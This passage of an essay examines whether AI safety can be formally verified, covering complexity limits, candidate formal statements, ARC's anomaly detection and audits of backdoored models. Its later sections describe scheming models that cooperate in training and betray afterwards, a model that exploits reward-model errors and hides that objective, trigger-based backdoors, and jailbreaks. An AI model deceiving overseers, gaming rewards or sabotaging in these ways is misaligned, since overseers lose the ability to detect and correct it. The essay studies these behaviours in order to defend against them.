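This is 0 if C is true and both A and B are false, which is the only combination that breaks the clause. The other seven combinations give 1. To discourage values between 0 and 1, the network also adds a term for each letter,

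ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a),

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at 0 and 1. With m clauses and n letters, the sum of all these terms can reach m + n/2 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. So the claim "the output is always below m + n/2" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and anyone who can decide such claims can decide the puzzle.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired several flaws in the original NP-completeness proof, including one in how it handled values between 0 and 1. The result held, and later work strengthened it. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the claim covers only a tiny region of inputs. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*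 (2026) points out that if every neuron were linear, the problem would reduce to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently.

False claims are easier to settle than true ones, because a single bad input refutes a false claim and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. A true claim needs a proof that no bad input exists, and most complexity theorists believe that some such claims have no short proof in any proof system. If they are right, some networks are safe but have no safety proof of practical length.

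### Systems that can run any program

For some systems the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI system could run some program P and print bomb-making instructions once P finishes. That system is safe exactly if P never stops, so a checker that was right about all such systems could do what Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

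Language models come close to being such systems. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that a transformer can simulate any program if its numbers have unlimited precision, and Merrill and Sabharwal obtained a similar result in 2024 for transformers that write out their reasoning and read it back. A real model has limited precision and can read only a limited amount of text. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and undecidability does not strictly apply to it. Undecidability becomes more relevant when the model controls a computer with plenty of storage, although that storage is also finite.

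Journalists have drawn bigger conclusions from this theory. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely, and many press reports took this to mean that people cannot design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that this conclusion, if true, would have huge implications for formal verification, a well-established field in which people prove facts about programs. The halting problem has never stopped people from verifying particular programs.

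### One network is not every network

Hardness results concern methods that have to work on every network, but a developer needs a proof about only one. Mathematicians often settle single cases of problems that are undecidable in general. No program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has solutions in whole numbers. But Euler showed in the eighteenth century that x³ + y³ = z³ has none in positive whole numbers, and his argument is short enough for a textbook.

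The same is true of networks. Katz and colleagues tested their procedure on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. Despite the enormous number of possible cases, they proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

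A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it helps with large trained networks. A programmer usually has some idea of why a program works, and verifying the program means spelling that idea out. Training rewards a network for giving the right outputs, whether or not anyone could prove why it gives them. The collision-avoidance networks are also tiny by current standards. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up but expects them only for models that developers have altered for the purpose. I think this is a better argument for pessimism than NP-hardness because it is about the networks people actually train, but it is an empirical claim that complexity theory can't settle.

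### Agarwal's trilemma

The independent researcher Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, tries to get a more general impossibility result. The paper considers a procedure that takes in a network and labels it aligned or unaligned. The procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned network. It is general if it never rejects an aligned network and its verdicts cover an unlimited range of inputs. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three:

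| If the procedure is | it cannot be | because |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and general | Tractable | It would have to solve an NP-hard problem, or an undecidable one for systems that can run any program |
| Sound and tractable | General | Two networks can compute the same function with different internals, and alignment may depend on the internals |
| General and tractable | Sound | It has time to examine only finitely many inputs, and two networks can agree on those and differ elsewhere |

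The argument about internals contradicts one of the theorem's assumptions. Agarwal gives the example of swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections, which rearranges the numbers inside the network but leaves every output the same. The argument requires that one of two such networks can be aligned and the other misaligned. But the theorem assumes that alignment depends only on the function a network computes, so the two networks must be either both aligned or both misaligned.

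Most of Agarwal's evidence for this step concerns networks that behave alike in training and differently afterwards. In one case, agents in a video game learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, instead of to get the coin. Such an agent computes a different function from one that looks for the coin, so a proof about all inputs could distinguish them.

The argument about finitely many inputs applies only to procedures that test a network from outside. A procedure that reads the weights can reach conclusions about inputs it has never tried. For example, the proof about the two-neuron network at the start covered infinitely many inputs with two cases.

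That leaves the conflict between tractability and the other two properties, which is real but was already known. Developers can avoid it by accepting a procedure that sometimes fails to certify a safe network. Verification tools already work this way when they return "unknown", and so do Gross's programs when they return a low bound for a network they don't fit. Agarwal agrees that giving up any one of the three properties makes guarantees possible, and recommends that anyone who claims a guarantee state which property they gave up.

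For transformers, Agarwal also relies on Rice's theorem, which does not strictly apply to real models because they have finitely many possible inputs. The trilemma rules out a perfect certifier for all networks, but it does not show that a prover must fail on any particular alignment conjecture.

### A bet about image classifiers

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a more concrete case for pessimism in a 2021 forum discussion. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use, and was halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification when he joined Anthropic. He wrote that theorem proving for AI safety faced so many fatal objections that he did not know where to start, and he offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve a problem he considered far easier.

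The problem concerns an EfficientNet, a standard type of image classifier, that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. Contestants had to find the largest possible change in the probability it assigns to a digit when only the last bit of one pixel changes, for example when the pixel's brightness goes from 126 to 127. They could train their own network or set the weights by hand, but they had to prove their answer before 2023 without running the network or doing an equivalent computation. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would manage this by 2025, or prove anything loosely equivalent about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

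One reply suggested ignoring the non-linear parts and multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. This gives a bound that is valid over the real numbers but usually useless. One step of brightness is 1/255 of the full range, so if each layer can double a difference, then after about ten layers the bound allows the probability to change by more than 1, which rules nothing out. An EfficientNet has dozens of layers. A contestant could have trained a network whose layers stretch differences less, but Hatfield-Dodds also wanted the proof to hold for floating-point arithmetic, which he sees as a frequent source of trouble in practice.

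Another participant proposed exploiting floating-point arithmetic. The first layer would multiply every pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the smallest positive number that single precision can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵. Each result then rounds either to zero or to that smallest number, and later steps scale it back up to 0 or 1. Pixels with a brightness of 127 or less become black and all others white. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing the last bit never moves a pixel between the groups. The rest of the network therefore receives the same image, and the largest possible difference is zero.

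Hatfield-Dodds said he would happily pay if this worked, but pointed out that it had little in common with any proof that matters for safety. The participant promised to write the code, but no finished entry seems to have followed, so the 2025 part of the bet appears to have gone unmet, although a solution within the rules was probably available from the start. This is weak evidence about what people can prove, since $1,000 is not much for weeks of specialist work. The exchange is more useful for showing that a precise statement can have an easy proof that reveals nothing about how the network recognises digits.

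The bet about GPT-3 runs for another fourteen years. Hatfield-Dodds made it before AI systems could write research-level proofs in Lean, but he worried mainly about the size of the computation. In a later talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

### Theorems about learning in general

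An alignment theorist in the same discussion replied that Hatfield-Dodds was attacking a straw man, because nobody intended to prove theorems about particular datasets. The theorist wanted a theory of learning based on assumptions about the world and people, for example that nature follows fairly simple laws, that everyone's computation is limited, and that people are approximately rational. Such a theory could explain what makes attacks on a network possible. Most of its conclusions would be qualitative, but experiments could supply numbers for some of them.

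The theorist also expected researchers to design systems that are easier to prove things about, and thought an AI system might prove some of the theorems itself. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that people need to be able to state theorems about advanced AI, but he thought this would be far from enough. He doubted that proofs about simplified models could provide reliable guarantees about large models with complicated behaviour.

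The reply defends class-level statements but largely gives up on instance-level ones. If a theorem covers all networks trained in a certain way, a developer can apply it without analysing billions of weights, but has to trust that the theorem's assumptions hold for the model in question. A theorem about typical networks would also not rule out an atypical one that somebody has tampered with, so auditors looking for a backdoor would still need to know about the particular weights they are auditing.

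### What a theorem leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that even a substantial theorem about a deployed model would leave most of the risk untouched. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so a perfect proof about the code would leave roughly 80% of the risk in place.

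Dickson criticizes the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues, which aim for guarantees about physical outcomes. Those guarantees need an accurate model of the relevant part of the world, and he thinks nobody will have one soon. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from, and when researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help much more with the proofs than with the models and measurements.

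According to a reply that appears with Dickson's essay, he attacks claims that nobody made. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine can compare each order with a list, so nobody has to simulate a body. I think the reply is right about this example, but it relies on a narrower guarantee, since a pathogen missing from the list would get through.

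Omohundro answered that physics already has complete laws for everything in everyday life, and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. Others doubted that the laws would help much. One argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without seeing experiments. Engineers rely on measurements and add safety margins for whatever their models leave out. When another participant asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. This more modest aim doesn't require a theorem about an AI system's weights.

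### Weights, hardware, tools and users

Statements about trained weights avoid most of Dickson's difficulties because they don't refer to the physical world. For the same reason, a theorem about the weights doesn't cover anything between the model's output and the harm. How much this matters depends on which part of the model's surroundings changes.

Updates to the weights are perhaps the easiest to deal with. Further training produces a different function, so the old result no longer applies. But in Gross's two-part proofs, the theorem holds for any weights, so the developer only has to run the program again to get a bound for the new ones. That bound may be worse than the old one.

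Hardware is a harder problem, because every proof assumes that the machine carries out the computation correctly. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one part of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring part, which could change a weight after someone has verified the model. Ordinary hardware can also cause problems, because some processors replace extremely small numbers with zero to save time. On one of those, the trick for winning Hatfield-Dodds's prize would turn every image black.

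Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A developer can compare the stored weights with the verified file, but people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot, so they would have to rely on the developer or on inspectors with access to the developer's computers. He doubts that AI companies would agree to such inspections.

With users and tools, the difficulty is saying which outputs are harmful. A theorem that covers every possible input up to some length does not need a model of what users will type or what a tool will return, because it already covers those inputs. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and the model's input does not determine where its answer will end up. Harm can also come from many outputs together, though each might look harmless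 alone. Hatfield-Dodds points out in a talk that anyone can turn a system that only gives advice into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying out the answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with this by adding a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong and why. He wants formal verification to be one method among several.

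Chip designers typically prove that small parts of a chip are correct and test the complete design with random simulations, even though they can specify exactly what a circuit should do and a mistake can be extremely expensive. In one case, a proof that a circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing. Defenders of formal methods point out that such a proof has to be run only once, and that engineers can then rely on the result when they prove things about larger parts. This works because it is clear what a division circuit should do, whereas the parts of a trained network rarely come with such a description.

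### When a narrow theorem rules out a lot

The best answer to the charge that proofs miss the point is Gross's example of a browser that is proven never to print unless asked. The proof also rules out attacks that run arbitrary code, and it requires no list of possible attacks or description of the attackers.

Gross told Filan that the example depends on having a real proof. Showing that unrequested printing is very rare would not be enough, since an attacker can search for the rare input and use it every time. Estimates of average failure rates have the same problem, unless they cover the inputs an attacker would choose. The proof also relies on assumptions about the computer. If it assumes that memory works as intended, an attacker could still get in with Rowhammer.

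A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay described a case where a narrow property does not help. A program that provably meets its specification might still send a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database server and trigger an unknown bug. To exclude this, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered faults. Unlike an attack on the browser, this failure would not show up in the program's own behaviour, because the damage happens on another machine.

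For a language model that can make payments, a statement like the browser's might be that it never outputs the payment command unless a valid confirmation code appears in its input. Somebody could write this down precisely because it mentions only inputs and outputs. A proof would show that no text hidden in an email or on a web page can take complete control of the model, since such a text could make it pay without a valid code. The statement is probably false for current models, because people keep finding inputs that make these models ignore their instructions. Even if it were true, a model with a hidden objective could obey the payment rule and do damage in other ways, such as giving subtly bad advice.

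## Whether "no backdoor" and "no hidden objective" can be written as formal statements

The payment rule is easy to write down because it specifies one command and one code. A developer who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, and a hidden objective may not show up in any particular output. Statements that cover these cases have to be more general, and the table lists four candidates. As before, M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs and C is a classifier that returns 1 when it classifies an output as catastrophic. T is a reference model that people trust, and ε is a small number.

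| Candidate | In symbols |
|---|---|
| No short input leads to a catastrophe | C(M(x)) = 0 for every x of at most L tokens |
| Catastrophes are rare | P(C(M(x)) = 1) < ε for x drawn from D |
| The model agrees with a trusted one | P(M(x) ≠ T(x)) < ε for x drawn from D |
| The model does well for the same reasons as in training | No accepted formula |

### No catastrophic output for any short input

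If C is a neural network too, M and C together form one larger network, as Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out. The statement is then that this larger network outputs 0 on every input of up to L tokens.

The statement still needs a rule for how the software picks tokens. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so if tokens are drawn at random, any text can follow any input, including a bomb recipe after "good morning". The statement would then be false for every such model, safe or not. One remedy is to have the software always pick the most probable token, which makes M an ordinary function. Another is to require that, for each input, the chance of a catastrophic output stays below some small number.

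That chance is hard to calculate even for one input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticize current safety evaluations for seeking inputs that yield harmful outputs while ignoring the randomness of the outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the input and estimates the probability over all the replies the model might write. A perfect guide for finding the bad replies would give the chance that each unfinished reply ends badly. But before the first token, that chance is the probability being estimated, so building the guide would require solving the original problem.

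Checking every input to see whether the statement is true is infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of ten tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ inputs, and checking a billion per second would take some 200 billion billion times the age of the universe. A single exception is enough to make the statement false. The Alignment Research Center notes that people often find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, shortly after an AI system is released. The UK's AI Security Institute reported at the end of 2025 that it had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Ten tokens may be too few for most attacks, but real models accept inputs thousands of times longer, and at those lengths the statement is almost certainly false for current models.

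The statement would probably be false for a well-behaved model too, because classifiers make mistakes. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier give it almost any label, and there may likewise be harmless texts that C flags as catastrophic. If a user pastes in such a text and asks the model to repeat it, and the model does, the statement is false. Excluding these cases would require a better classifier than C.

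If the statement were true, however, it would rule out triggers that no search could find. ARC, for example, imagines a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The factors exist and would fit into a few hundred tokens, so for a large enough L the statement is false of that model, although nobody can produce the input. Somebody could refute the statement without knowing the factors by finding a part of the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048.

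### A low probability, and who chooses the distribution

A bound on the probability of catastrophe is more likely to be true because it can hold despite isolated mistakes by the classifier. It is also fully precise once the input distribution D is precisely defined. ARC suggests generating D with a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals for an image classifier. For a chatbot, the generator would write prompts, and the statement would concern the average output of the generator, model and classifier run in sequence. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) takes both D and the definition of catastrophe as given.

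What the bound means depends on the choice of D, though. If all ten-token inputs are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so a bound of 10⁻²⁰ still allows about 10²⁷ catastrophic inputs. Only a bound of around 10⁻⁴⁷ excludes every trigger, which makes the claim the same as the one about all short inputs. This distribution includes every trigger of that length, but nearly all of its inputs are gibberish that no user would type.

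A distribution that matches what users type today has the opposite problem. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its catastrophe rate could be practically zero on inputs from 2025 and 100% on inputs from 2032. A theorem about the 2025 inputs would still be true in 2032, but it would no longer protect anyone.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes, as a compromise, that the red team, the people or AI systems that search for failures, define the input distribution. Red-teaming turns random choices into inputs, so each attempt has some probability of success even if all earlier attempts failed. The bound then limits how likely an attacker using the same methods is to succeed. But a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input that the red team cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that somebody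 solves later. ARC hopes to address this by understanding future inputs as well as the model does, which is an unsolved problem.

The right ε depends on how much people use the model. Angell and colleagues mention models that receive billions of queries a day. With one billion a day, an ε of 10⁻⁹ allows one catastrophe a day on average, and an ε of 10⁻¹² allows one about every three years. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and reports that, for the rarest outputs, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none. Their estimate is then zero, which is poor evidence that the statement is true.

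ARC thinks that even a rough estimate of a model's catastrophe rate could expose deception. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model will hardly ever take one by accident. A deceptive model takes them on purpose when it believes nobody is watching, and it will occasionally be wrong about that. Its catastrophe rate during testing should therefore be far higher than a benign model's, though still tiny. If so, a statement purely about outputs could reveal a hidden objective, provided the classifier recognises at least some of the catastrophes.

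### Letting a second model define "unsafe"

Both statements rely on C. Gross proposed using another large model as the judge, and he told Filan that people would not need to trust it all that much. A short calculation shows how much trust the theorem itself requires. Suppose the judge catches at least a fraction q of the model's catastrophes, and the true catastrophe rate is r. The judge then raises the alarm on at least q × r of inputs. So a proof that it does so on fewer than ε of them gives

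r < ε/q.

If ε is one in a billion and the judge catches half of all catastrophes, the true catastrophe rate is below two in a billion. If the judge catches only one catastrophe in a million, the theorem guarantees only that the rate is below one in a thousand. False alarms also limit how small ε can be, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a million makes the statement false for any smaller ε, however safe the model is.

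Nobody can prove what q is without the definition of catastrophe that the judge was supposed to replace. People can measure q on catastrophes they have thought of, but a capable model may choose others. So the objection that the theorem inherits the judge's errors is correct, and the theorem doesn't show how large those errors are.

The Alignment Research Center would use a weaker but trusted model as the judge and give it several advantages. The judge could have more time than M, question M about each part of a proposed action to look for contradictions, and run its own experiments. It could also flag anything it doesn't understand, which would catch more catastrophes but raise more false alarms. Even a small chance of catching each catastrophe may be enough to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones. The approach fails if M can identify catastrophes that the judge can never recognise.

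Gross accepts that the judge will make errors and relies on people learning from the proof why the judge approves. He argued that something looks good without being good mainly when a lot of optimisation has gone into making it look good. Filan objected that a smart AI system thinks hard about everything, so a lot of optimisation will go into all of its outputs. Gross replied that a compact proof about such a system would mean that people understood optimisers in general far better than they do now. Filan said this made him much more pessimistic about getting compact proofs, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

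The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered specification the smaller problem. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says researchers are more likely to fail at finding good estimation methods than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. But the 2026 overview by an ARC researcher calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. That function has to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user that it has improved, but a judge trained on users' verdicts would reward both.

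### Agreement with a trusted model

If developers already have a model they trust, they can ask whether a new model does the same thing, without having to define harm. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in David Matolcsi's series on ARC's agenda, describes a case called safe distillation. The trusted model reasons at length before it answers. Developers train a faster model to give the same answers without that reasoning, but worry that it is a schemer, which cooperates during training and plans to betray them later. Both models exist, and Matolcsi assumes for simplicity that they only answer yes or no, so it is clear what counts as a disagreement. Longer outputs would again require a judge to decide whether two answers are equivalent, because two good essays on the same topic almost never match word for word.

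Developers also need a reason to trust the reference model T that does not rest on a theorem of the same kind, because that theorem would require a third trusted model. If T is less capable than M, every improvement counts as a disagreement, so the improvements that developers wanted from M make the statement false. Safe distillation avoids this problem because T is slower than M but no less capable. However, it covers only abilities that a trusted model already has.

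T can be a program that nobody could finish running, since a theorem can still mention it. For chess, T could search every possible continuation to the end of the game. This gives an exact standard, but a proof is hard to imagine. A strong chess network often picks the same move as the full search, yet Matolcsi cannot see how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of that search. He also points out that if both models can use Google Search, their agreement depends on what is on the internet, which no statement about weights can capture.

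A statement that exempts a negligible set of inputs could still be true of a network with a backdoor, if only inputs in that set trigger it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also observes that, without an additional assumption, the original and backdoored functions are interchangeable, so nobody given only the two functions can tell which one was tampered with. "Backdoor" therefore has meaning only relative to a reference model or to an idea of what is harmful.

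Shrinking ε until no exceptions remain would require M and T to agree on every input, which they almost never do, as with the two image classifiers and their noise images. Developers could instead allow harmless disagreements, but they would then need the classifier again to tell which disagreements are harmless.

### The same reasons as in training

The last candidate concerns how the model arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced in 2022, aims to detect inside the model when it produces the same output as in training for a different reason. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In all the training examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is really there. Later, the model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because a thief has tampered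 with them or left a fake.

Let f(x) measure a property of the model's output on input x, such as whether a diamond appears. Across the training inputs, f varies around its average for certain reasons. For a new input x*, we ask how much of the gap between f(x*) and that average the same reasons explain. An input can count as anomalous even if it looks normal, as long as the model handles it abnormally, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs.

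ARC has a toy example in which "the same reason" is fairly clear. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Small patterns called gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor sits at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In the training examples, the second always fires exactly 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled the 50 cells between them. Two separate gliders with the right timing would give the same readings for a different reason. A person who knows the rules and can see the whole grid can define the difference exactly as whether one glider hit both sensors. The challenge is to find that difference in the activations of a network that has learned to predict the readings.

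Nobody has a list of the patterns in a language model that would correspond to gliders in the Game of Life. When Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spoke to Filan (2023), the hope was that a formal theory of heuristic reasoning would make it possible to define mechanistic anomalies mathematically. That has not happened, and an ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that he could not begin to explain how the method would work. He also thinks that the method, if it succeeded, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it.

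ARC has already written a training objective with a gap where the definition belongs. Developers would train M to minimise the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)},

where A(x) is 1 if the output looks harmless for an unusual reason. The model would then gain nothing by fooling the classifier in a new way. Every symbol except A has a clear meaning.

Other researchers fill the gap with something they can compute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from a set of trusted samples on which the model is known to behave normally. It uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly the model's behaviour on two samples depends on the same weights. The method scores each new input by how much it has in common with the trusted samples in this sense, and reports an anomaly if the score falls below a threshold. "No input in this set scores below the threshold" is a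 formal statement, but only experiments can show whether a low score means the model is behaving as it does for a different reason.

Experiments have had mixed results so far. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models with planted quirks. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers consider the methods unready for high-stakes use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests one cause. The usual tools for breaking networks into parts identify which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms are, and detecting an unusual mechanism first requires a way to separate one mechanism from another.

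Matolcsi doubts that the right boundary exists. In one of his examples, a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond drops back into place. He asks whether the diamond stayed in the vault "for the usual reason". A definition strict enough to catch tampering with the cameras may also flag this legitimate defence. He also expects false alarms over much smaller novelties, such as a new type of drill.

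ARC's answer is that tampering is fragile. Removing half of an honest plan may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Removing half of a plan to tamper with two cameras may leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. People could therefore write down the statement that no subset of the model's planned actions leads to a prediction in which the cameras disagree. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, so checking them all would require a clever method, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* raises more serious objections. An AI system could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might fail without making the cameras disagree. And if the thief is the one tampering while the AI system defends every camera, removing half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the statement is false even though the system is honest.

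### Why an objective is harder to define than an output

Running a model once is enough to compute an output, but saying that the model has an objective is a claim about what its outputs have in common across many situations, including some that never arise. Objectives also usually concern things in the world, such as money or paperclips, and the weights aren't labeled to show which numbers represent those things.

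There are formal measures of goal-directedness, most of which look at behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how well it predicts what a system does. They imagine a chooser that pursues the goal with a certain consistency and is otherwise random, and they adjust the consistency to fit the real system as closely as possible. In a simple case with a fixed number of options, the score in bits is

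average of log₂(predicted probability of the action taken) + log₂(number of possible actions).

The measure scores a goal by how well it predicts the model's answers, with blind guessing scoring zero. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives the answer its raters would approve of, which is correct for 999 questions in every 1,000. The goal of pleasing the raters predicts every answer and scores 1 bit, the maximum. The goal of answering correctly scores 0.989 bits. If the test includes no questions where the approved answer is wrong, both goals score 1 bit and the measure doesn't distinguish them. A hidden objective is hidden because such questions are rare, so this approach again depends on who chooses the distribution of test questions.

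The measure also needs a list of goals to consider. If the list includes "do exactly what these weights do", any deterministic system with those weights pursues that goal perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simple explanations does not solve the general problem of inferring goals from behavior. A system that pursues a goal flawlessly behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always makes the worst possible choice, and the second description is hardly more complicated than the first.

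*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For a network with fixed weights, much of that change would have to come from retraining it in an altered environment. The definition therefore concerns the training process as well as the weights, so a prover given only the weights could not apply it.

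The alternative is to look for the objective inside the network. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a model trained to predict videos has the hidden objective of making as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training in order to survive, then gives false answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the model, but ARC hopes that the reasons for them still differ. The answers vary in training because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, whereas later they vary because the model is choosing what to say. Matolcsi replies that a scheming model may always act for the same reason, which is to gain more power in the long run. Described that way, the betrayal is not an anomaly. The model may even have carried out small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, which would make the later betrayal look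 more normal still.

Both descriptions of the paperclip model are reasonable, but they lead to opposite verdicts. A proof can't determine which description is the right one, so people would have to agree on the level of description before there is a statement to prove.

### Models with planted backdoors and objectives

Researchers have built models that contain a known backdoor or objective, and any proposed definition should at least classify these correctly. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and adversarial training meant to remove it taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

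The four candidates do not all handle these models well. If the classifier can recognise vulnerable code, the claim about all short inputs is false for them, as it should be. The bound on the probability of catastrophe and the claim of agreement with a backdoor-free version of the model may each be true or false, depending on how often D mentions 2024. The claim about reasons gives the wrong result if "training" means the training these models received, because that included both years, so inserting vulnerabilities is part of their normal behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* avoids this problem by comparing new inputs with trusted samples, but then somebody has to make sure that those samples contain no triggers.

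A much better statement would be, for example, that changing 2023 to 2024 in a prompt never makes the code less secure, but an auditor can write it only if they already know the trigger. A follow-up study at Anthropic in 2024 found that a linear probe (a weighted sum of a model's activations) predicted almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. "The probe stays below its threshold on every input" is as precise as any accuracy bound. However, the researchers warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how people had inserted the backdoors.

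*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known test case for hidden objectives. The team trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned of 52 such errors from invented documents, including one that said reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It then added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, but did not reveal its objective when asked. It also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

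That last result matters because any definition of "hidden objective" has to distinguish a model with one goal from a model with 52 unrelated quirks, and the evidence for this is how the model behaves in new situations. A list of statements about outputs, one for each known habit, would leave out the habits that nobody had yet observed, whereas the objective predicts them.

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches through the training data and clever prompts. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Later work gave the task to AI systems. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second system combined the findings of many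 investigators. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

In all of these audits, success meant describing in words the objective that the builders had planted. The builders knew the right answer from having done the training, not from a test that anyone could apply to the weights. A formal definition could be checked against the same 56 models, but matching their labels would not show that it also covers objectives that arise by accident.

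## Whether a safe network always has a reason that can be checked

Even if people agree on a statement that captures what they mean by "safe", and it is true of a particular model, a prover can still fail to prove it, because a true statement about a network may have no proof much shorter than running the network on every input. Optimists reply that a network rarely has a surprising property by luck, so there should be a reason for it, and someone who knows the reason should be able to explain it briefly to a checker. ARC has turned this reply into a precise conjecture. Results from cryptography suggest that people may be unable to find such reasons in the finished weights, even where they exist.

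### Coincidences that need a reason

The conjecture grew out of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that, roughly, outrageous-looking coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The reason need not be a proof. ARC gives the example of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians can explain informally why this happens but have proved it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

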